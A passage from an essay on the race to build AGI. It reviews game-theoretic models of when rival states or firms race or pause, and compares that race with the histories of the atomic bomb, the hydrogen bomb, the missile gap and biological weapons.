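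With an enmity of 0.5, the leader and follower stop cutting safety when the leader's safety level is 0.6. The follower could still win by lowering its own level to 0.3, but losing to the safer leader is worth just as much to it. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead leaves room for safety, although the leader in the model starts out ahead rather than getting ahead by hurrying.

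The overall risk depends on how many teams there are and what they know. With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

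The maximum matters because it determines how much a team gains by cutting corners. If teams differ widely in capability, dropping a few precautions rarely changes who wins. If they hardly differ, the level of precaution decides who wins, and when the maximum is near 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little, building trust between teams, and merging them. Merging would leave fewer competitors but give more power to whoever ran the merged project.

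### What rivals know about each other

In the table's most surprising column, disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing. Two such teams each have an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But the cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster to the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so it has no reason to cut.

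Knowing a rival's progress can also reduce the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of only 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows its rival's.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect of information depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, but in theirs a weaker state sometimes does. They use a number called *decisiveness* to measure how much small leads matter. A state that leads by 0.1 after precautions are subtracted wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain in speed does more to raise a state's chance of winning.

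When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, open information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. AGI may fit that description if it comes mainly from making today's models larger.

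This result complicates the idea that a careful country should invite inspectors. Inspectors who reassured a rival about safety might also reveal that the rival was only weeks behind. In a close and decisive race, it would probably be better for inspectors to report on safety practices and reveal as little as possible about capability. The result also weakens Kreps's hope that ending uncertainty would make the world more stable, since greater certainty might reveal a close contest.

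They also considered what happens if the loser tests dangerous systems too. Safety then becomes a public good, and each state leaves more of the work to the other. When winner and loser affect the risk equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or the other's capabilities, each chooses a safety level 55% as high as when only the winner's test matters. The exception is when they would choose maximum safety in both cases.

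In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. A capable trailing state with a bitter enemy may cut corners to get ahead. Making the technology safer can also lead states to take more risks with it, which offsets some of the benefit.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

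*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Whatever they choose, one of them builds AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with a lower probability, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

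Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by

*(0.5 − x) × (A − B)*.

If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a trust dilemma, which RAND calls a coordination game.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be a quarter. Accelerating alone then gains 2, and a country's payoffs are:

| This country, its rival | If the danger costs 1 | If the danger costs 3 |
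|---|---|---|
| Baseline, baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated, baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated, accelerated | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline, accelerated | 3 | 1 |

When the loss from the danger is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 5 each instead of 6. When the loss is 3, a country whose rival stays at the baseline pace does worse by accelerating than by staying there too. Both can then safely stay at that pace, provided each trusts the other to do so.

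In both columns, a country should accelerate if it thinks its rival will. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country causes all the extra danger, so a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. If the second country's acceleration increased the harm by more than 2, that country would do better to remain careful.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in each period until AGI arrives. Players in ordinary repeated games may cooperate because cheating can be punished later. But a country that cheats and gets AGI has ended the game, so the threat of punishment works only while AGI is likely to be some way off. Cooperation also depends on the payoffs before AGI arrives. If the danger counts as a loss of 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, two countries that have committed themselves to a fixed pace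 will both stay careful if care gives each of them at least 0.11 more per period than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, care has to give each of them at least 1 more. A company that releases models faster may well earn more before AGI arrives, which would make restraint harder.

Katzke and Futerman believe the dangers of a race to superintelligence are great enough to make it a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that races against a cooperating rival gets 2, and the rival gets 0. Cooperation then has the higher expected payoff whenever a country thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will cooperate. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

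The payoff numbers are illustrative, and how much a country must trust its rival depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one that cooperates. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, a country needs to be at least 72% confident that its rival will cooperate. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a verification system that gives only moderate confidence would no longer be enough. Someone who fears domination can therefore accept that the race is a trust dilemma and still reject a weakly verified agreement.

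*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with a game in which countries that hold back build nothing. If a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, mutual restraint is stable as long as that outcome is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Both are measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If everyone dying is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% chance is enough. This condition doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody loses if neither country builds. How bad it is to lose affects only how much the countries need to trust each other.

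A reader of the post replied that leaders might value winning more than this suggests, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the same argument. The hope of a cure for aging makes a mutual ban harder to sustain, but it does less to undermine an agreement to build slowly, since leaders could still expect the cure under such an agreement.

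*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation could become possible once the model also includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. As in the RAND model, cooperation depends on governments believing that the danger is large.

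### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, and calculate how large the danger must be for it to do so. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. In their model, each of two states either races, with a safety level of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. The chance of losing control is therefore 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. They base the 15% figure on surveys of researchers.

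A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss to the rival is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. That advantage is 1 in the main example, so a safe loss there is worth 0. Loss of control has a payoff of −*C*. If *C* is 3, loss of control is three times as bad as a safe win is good, relative to a safe loss.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

*1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ uncertainty))*.

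With an uncertainty of 0.1, racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by about 4.5. Two equal states each win half the time if both pause, but if only one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time.

A state *joins* a pause that its rival is already keeping if *C* is at least

*advantage ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1*,

and it pauses *alone*, while its rival races, if *C* is at least

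*s × advantage ÷ (1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × q − 1*.

Here *s* is the safety level of a racing state, *b* is (1 − *s*) divided by the uncertainty, and *q* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Applying each formula to the leader and the laggard gives four thresholds:

| | Joins a pause | Pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | at any cost | 1.35 |
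| Laggard, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If one breaks the pause, its chance of a safe win rises by 19.5 percentage points to 69.5% (85% of about 82%), but it creates a 12.3% chance of losing control. It should therefore break the pause only if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

A state that pauses alone achieves much less, because its rival will probably win and is still taking the 15% risk. Pausing cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%, but it also cuts the state's own chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%. The second drop is nearly nine times as large as the first, so pausing alone makes sense only if catastrophe is at least that many times as bad as victory is good.

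A leader with a gap of 0.2 wins 88% of the time if both states pause. If it breaks the pause, it wins 97% of the time but wins safely only 82.5% of the time, so it has no reason to break it. It can also pause alone and still beat a racing laggard 62% of the time. The laggard does have a reason to race, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If the leader races, the laggard's caution hardly changes the danger, since the leader will almost certainly win.

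Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, each will pause if the other does, but both will race if they don't trust each other. In *Safe Harmony*, a joint pause is the only stable outcome. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Two equal states are in Preemption if *C* is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. With a gap of 0.2, they are in Preemption below 1.35, in Subversion between 1.35 and 3.6, and in Safe Harmony above 3.6. There, the leader will pause whatever happens, so the laggard can pause without having to trust anyone. If the other numbers stay the same, there is no Trust range once the gap exceeds about 0.13.

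A clear leader can start a pause by itself if it wants one and both governments fear loss of control enough. But at costs between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader's caution gives the laggard an opportunity.

The thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers. If the uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.1, two equal states join a pause when *C* is above about 0.8 and pause alone when it is above 2.2. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, though, one of the states always builds it, so the number measures luck in the race. An uncertainty of 0.1 is the same as a decisiveness of 10 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

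### A pause that can still win

The word "pause" is misleading here, because a state that pauses in this model keeps building superintelligence, slowly and with perfect safety, and can win the race. Roussel and colleagues call the choice a moratorium, but such a state is more like the government in the opening example that keeps its six months of testing than one that cancels the project.

If a state stopped building altogether while its rival raced, it would have no chance of winning, and the rival would still create the same 15% risk that both would have created by racing. Stopping alone would therefore be irrational in this model, no matter how terrible loss of control was. A joint moratorium might still benefit both states, but the model includes no outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence. In the forum post's game, which includes that outcome, neither country ever gains by refraining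 alone.

The thresholds do not show that a ban on superintelligence would be stable. They are better evidence for building it slowly, but even that assumes slow development removes the danger completely. If slow development still carried a 5% risk, pausing would do less to prevent a catastrophe.

### Racing when success is worse than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms, because countries do not build AI systems themselves. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

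Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

As an invented example, suppose that a safe win is worth 1 to a firm, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and doom costs every firm 1. If AGI has a 60% chance of causing doom, winning the race has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. A firm that stays out while others build AGI expects −0.6. If it joins as one of five equal competitors, it expects −0.52, because it has a one-in-five chance of winning if AGI is safe. The firm therefore joins, even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

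The firm would be right to leave if its departure cut the chance of doom by more than 8 percentage points, since it gives up only 0.08 by leaving. A minor company could never reduce the risk that much, but one of the two or three leading ones might, particularly if its rivals slowed down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads others to slow down. The pressure to keep up with rivals could also explain why some company heads call for regulation while investing heavily in AI, since a rule that binds everyone removes that pressure.

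Which remedies help depends on the number of firms. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. A limit on computing power could therefore help when there are many firms and do harm when there are few. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed could also help, since private firms would respond by becoming more cautious. Such a project would be nearly the opposite of the Manhattan-style programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed.

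### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) finds a similar trap for countries. It uses real options theory, which deals with investments that a company can delay but not undo. For instance, a company with the right to drill for oil often does well to wait, because the price may fall. Waiting is normally worth more when the future is more uncertain, so a technology as unpredictable as AGI should make governments patient.

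In Tan's model, the value of AGI rises and falls at random, and two states each decide when to deploy it. The second to deploy gets almost nothing, so each state wants to deploy slightly before the other, which pushes deployment earlier until going first is no better than following. If the leader's AGI causes a catastrophe, both states suffer equally, so the harm cancels out when a state compares going first with following.

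Suppose the prize is worth 100 and AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 400. The state that goes first expects 80 − 80, or 0, while the other expects −80. If each state would lose 1,000 instead, they expect −120 and −200. Going first is better by 80 in both cases, and would be even if each state stood to lose a million.

Tan calls the range of conditions in which states deploy AGI at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it raises the value AGI must have to be worth deploying, but doesn't make states deploy any later. Tan therefore expects that "warning shots", accidents that fall short of extinction, would not slow the race.

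In the revised version of the model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two remedies eliminate the region. One makes whoever deploys AGI liable for the harm to both states, and the other gives the loser a share of the prize. Tan argues that liability would deter a developer even though nobody could collect damages after extinction, because the developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. That might work for companies, but no court could impose liability on the United States or China. A promise to share the prize would raise the same problem as Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, since the winner could break it.

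*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that an intermediary arrange for laboratories to share computing power and data. The intermediary would charge a fee that covers the extra risk from the faster progress that sharing brings, and exclude laboratories that try to bypass it. The paper proves that this eventually closes the suicide region, but only by assuming that sharing is worth much more to the laboratories than the fee. The scheme also has to start before AI progress becomes too fast.

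### Which assumptions drive the results

In Tan's model, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if the danger is the same whether or not a state waits. If waiting cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, the harm would no longer cancel out, and a state would wait if that harm exceeded 1,600. Waiting could reduce the danger by giving the rival time to finish its own safety work or by persuading the rival to wait too.

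Much of the disagreement between the models is about how much one state's restraint reduces the total danger. In Tan's model, restraint doesn't reduce it at all. In the RAND model, restraint avoids all of the extra danger if the rival has not accelerated, but none of it if the rival has. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, restraint reduces the danger by less than 3 points for one of two equal states facing a racing rival, and by more than 9 points for a clear leader. The models can't be used to find the right figure, which depends on how careful the rival is and how it would respond.

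Tan says his result differs from RAND's because RAND's countries choose before a race has begun, whereas his are already in one. In RAND's repeated game, too, cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. These results favour seeking an agreement early, but governments may not believe in the danger until late.

Most of the models also treat a country as a single player with a clear view of its own interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration is also trying to win the next election, which may matter more to it than a risk ten years away. And these models assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence, although the loser might later build its own.

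### Why a model cannot supply the moral weights

A formal model takes the value of each outcome as given. Katzke and Futerman show how much the decision to race depends on those values. They imagine an American government that estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance, if it holds back, that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that considers domination as bad as extinction will build it. They contrast this government with Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Someone with Compton's view could accept both probabilities and still decide not to build superintelligence.

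The thresholds for a pause depend on the same judgement. If domination would last forever and halve the value of life, extinction is twice as bad as domination, measured from a good future. Roussel and colleagues measure from a safe defeat instead, which makes *C* equal to 1, and two equal states should then race. If domination has only a 10% chance of being permanent and future generations count, extinction is about 20 times as bad and *C* is about 19. Even the laggard should then pause alone. Both cases assume the same chances of winning and of losing control, and differ only in their view of tyranny and the future.

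The choice also depends on whose losses the government counts. Suppose *C* is 1 for Americans, and that foreigners would suffer just as much from extinction but don't care which country wins. Americans are 4% of humanity, so counting everyone equally multiplies the harm of extinction by 25 but adds nothing to the benefit of an American victory. *C* rises to 25, so a government that counts everyone equally should pause, even though racing would be better for its own citizens.

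Racing can be an equilibrium and still be wrong. In game theory, a "rational" choice best serves a player's own preferences, which may be selfish or mistaken. The farmer in Kenya is not a player in any of these games, so his death counts in them only if a player cares about it.

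## What history shows about racing and restraint

The governments that built nuclear and biological weapons often had to decide without knowing how dangerous the technology was or what their rivals wanted, information that players in a formal model usually have.

### The race against a German bomb

By 1939, scientists in many countries knew that a nuclear fission bomb was possible in theory. German chemists had discovered fission, and some of the best nuclear physicists still worked in Germany, so scientists who had fled to Britain and America feared that Hitler would have the bomb first. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1941 mainly because of this fear. The fear was reasonable, since the Allies knew little about the German work and misjudging it could have lost them the war.

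The German programme turned out to be small. In 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and their scientists never built a working reactor. Allied investigators learned this from papers they found in Strasbourg in November 1944, after the United States had spent about two years racing a rival that had dropped out.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project from Britain, left when he heard the news. He had already begun to doubt the project's purpose. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran it, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat stayed for some months because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear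 Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. Some told him they stayed to find out whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his departure could not prompt a debate.

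Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July. Japan was still fighting, which gave the government another reason to continue, but people like Rotblat had joined because they feared a German bomb. The government in the opening example should decide beforehand what it will do if it learns that its rival has given up, because otherwise it will probably find a new reason to hurry.

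### Could the test have ignited the atmosphere?

Some physicists feared that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. According to Physics Today, Robert Oppenheimer took the problem seriously enough to take a train from Berkeley to Chicago in the summer of 1942 to discuss it with Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought the chance was very low.

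Compton's limit of three in a million comes from an interview he gave years later to the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes that figure from Buck's article, but Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large. Bethe said in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of igniting the atmosphere. Compton's remark about the slavery of the Nazis comes from the same interview. The limit may still be sensible, but the interview is poor evidence that the Manhattan Project ever set one.

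Bethe had good reason to be confident. A reaction can spread through the air only if it releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. In a calculation written up in 1946, physicists deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and found that, at every temperature, the air would still lose energy faster than the reaction released it. They nevertheless recommended further work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

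Their caution was wise, because weapons physicists made serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb called Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT). The explosion was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

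The 1945 test also spread fallout. The National Security Archive reports that medical specialists warned senior officials beforehand that radioactive dust might require evacuating nearby towns. Groves took some precautions, partly to avoid lawsuits, but he also wanted to keep the test secret, and the army evacuated nobody. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reports that infant deaths downwind fell steadily between 1940 and 1960 except in 1945, when they rose sharply, especially in the three months after the test. The timing is a strong reason to suspect that fallout caused the increase, though it doesn't prove it.

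The Manhattan Project carefully studied the risk to the whole world but gave less priority to a smaller risk to people who did not know they were in danger. Physicists could study the global risk because they could write down the reaction they feared and calculate an upper limit on it. No one can yet do the same for the risk that a superintelligence escapes control.

### The offer to give up the bomb

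American leaders understood early that the atomic bomb could lead to catastrophe. In a memo of April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson explained the nearly finished weapon to President Truman and warned that it might one day destroy modern civilization (Mian and Pelopidas, 2022). In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating before an arms race started.

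In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer drew up the most detailed proposal for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the group believed that inspections alone could not stop countries from cheating, so it proposed a new United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that none would have a great advantage if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

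Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. His version promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and removed the veto the Soviet Union could have used to block punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States could back out after the survey having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before committing themselves.

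The Soviet counterproposal was equally one-sided. It would have required the United States to destroy all its bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. In December ten members of the United Nations commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

A fairer American plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Stalin was fully committed from August 1945 to building a bomb, and that the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb. Many American officials saw little need for an agreement because they expected to keep their monopoly for many years. Groves compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. Two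 of the government's chief scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One work it discusses concludes that a rival cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if the plan locks in the leader's advantage. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans to offer rivals a deal from a position of strength. The United States made the Soviet Union such an offer after using the bomb twice, and the Soviet Union chose to build its own bomb.

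### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test shocked Washington, and a group led by the physicist Edward Teller called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York describes their report, which the government kept secret until 1974.

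All eight advisers present opposed a crash programme, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six wrote that nobody should ever produce the Super, because it might become "a weapon of genocide", and hoped that American restraint would set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing" in any light, but linked American restraint to a worldwide pledge, arguing that other countries could probably detect a test that broke it.

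The advisers' argument did not depend on trusting Stalin. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build the weapon anyway, but argued that the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also wanted to improve those bombs and make more of them.

Supporters of the Super replied that the Soviet Union was bound to succeed eventually. They argued that holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Truman sided with them in January 1950.

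York, who had directed one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, later estimated what would have happened if Truman had followed the advisers. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have started a crash programme after detecting the first Soviet test that used some fusion, in August 1953. The dates for the first true hydrogen bombs are then:

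| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought Soviet scientists would probably have taken longer without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a better design existed and left fallout they could analyse. In the worst case, the two countries would have drawn roughly level, but the United States would still have had more atomic bombs and greater capacity to make new weapons. York thought restraint had well under a 50% chance of leading to a lasting agreement, but that the risk was small enough to be worth taking.

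The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design his country's hydrogen bomb, was more pessimistic. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was in a better position than York to judge, and his account makes an agreement seem even less likely. But York estimated the danger on the assumption that the Soviet Union would go ahead, so restraint might have been reasonable even if Sakharov was right.

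The case for restraint in 1949 was strong because the United States could detect a Soviet test and already had a sufficient deterrent. Neither condition is certain with AGI. Training a model leaves no fallout to detect, and a superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that deterrents would survive, a country today is in much the same position as the United States was then and can let its rival go first, but this doesn't hold if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could defeat those deterrents.

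### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a bomb to America. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States was expected to have. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

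President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not tell the public about those flights. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had dozens, so the gap was in America's favour.

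Kennedy's government built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and he thought the arsenal had influenced those plans. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The false alarm also benefited groups such as the Air Force, which would operate the new missiles and gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Rendall and colleagues compare this to technology companies' lobbying about a Chinese race to superintelligence, because groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. This is a reason to seek independent estimates, though a company's warning may be true even if the company stands to gain from it.

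Governments can misjudge a rival's progress in either direction, so discounting every alarm won't prevent mistakes. American officials overestimated Germany's bomb programme and the Soviet missile force, but they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. Had they assumed in 1946 that the Soviet Union was slower than it looked, they would have been even more wrong. Better intelligence did more good than either optimism or pessimism. Reconnaissance satellites showed that much of the hurry to build missiles was unnecessary, and they cost far less than the missiles.

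### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop making biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers had concluded that germs were slow and unpredictable on the battlefield, and that poorer countries might learn from the American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also told a speechwriter, William Safire, that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

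The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then led negotiations for a 1972 treaty that banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

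In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a leading scientist defected in 1989, and in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it existed.

The Soviet germ weapons programme is the clearest case of a rival betraying restraint, but the United States doesn't seem to have been much worse off for renouncing the weapons. Nobody attacked it with germs, and its nuclear deterrent was unaffected. It did face a danger it didn't know about, and might have spent more on vaccines and other defences if it had known. But keeping its own germ weapons would not have protected it from Soviet ones, and a second large programme would have created more opportunities for a leak. Nearly all the people known to have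 died because of the Soviet programme were Soviet citizens.

An advocate of racing to AGI can fairly object that Nixon gave up something he hardly wanted. A rival that secretly built a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a treaty without inspections would be reckless. The case is more encouraging about the danger of losing control of AGI. If a country fears this more than domination by a rival, the rival's cheating is not a good reason to cheat as well, because each extra programme adds another chance of disaster.

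### Why the bomb stayed

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall asks how states adopt a technology that threatens their existence and then fail to get rid of it. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. In his summary of the article, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall argues that this failed in the 1940s because people did not agree that the bomb was such a threat. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the bomb, which made it hard to give up.

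Florian Rabitz describes a similar trap for new technologies in general. Early on, uncertainty and unequal power prevent strong agreements. By the time these obstacles shrink, societies have grown dependent on the technology.

Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far worse. If deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, a president who serves for eight years has about a 92% chance of leaving office before it fails, but the chance that it fails within a century is 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to later ones. Surveys during the Cold War found that many Americans thought a nuclear war was fairly likely to kill them, yet few named it as one of the country's biggest problems. They saw it as a distant danger that they could do nothing about.

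Rendall thinks AI may follow the same pattern if keeping it under control is a continuing task, with a small risk each year, rather than a problem that researchers solve once. Each further step might then look like a good bet to the people taking it. This history matters for a country that plans to race now and be careful later, because the companies, armies and voters that benefit from the technology will by then have more to lose from a pause.

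But Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although even countries of modest means could have built them. It argues that most of the others weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building them. So states can forgo a powerful weapon when they judge that they are safer without it. Many of those countries, however, relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and neither of the two leading powers ever gave up its own. In the race to AGI, the United States and China are more like those two powers than like countries without the bomb, such as Sweden or Brazil.

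### Where the nuclear analogy fails

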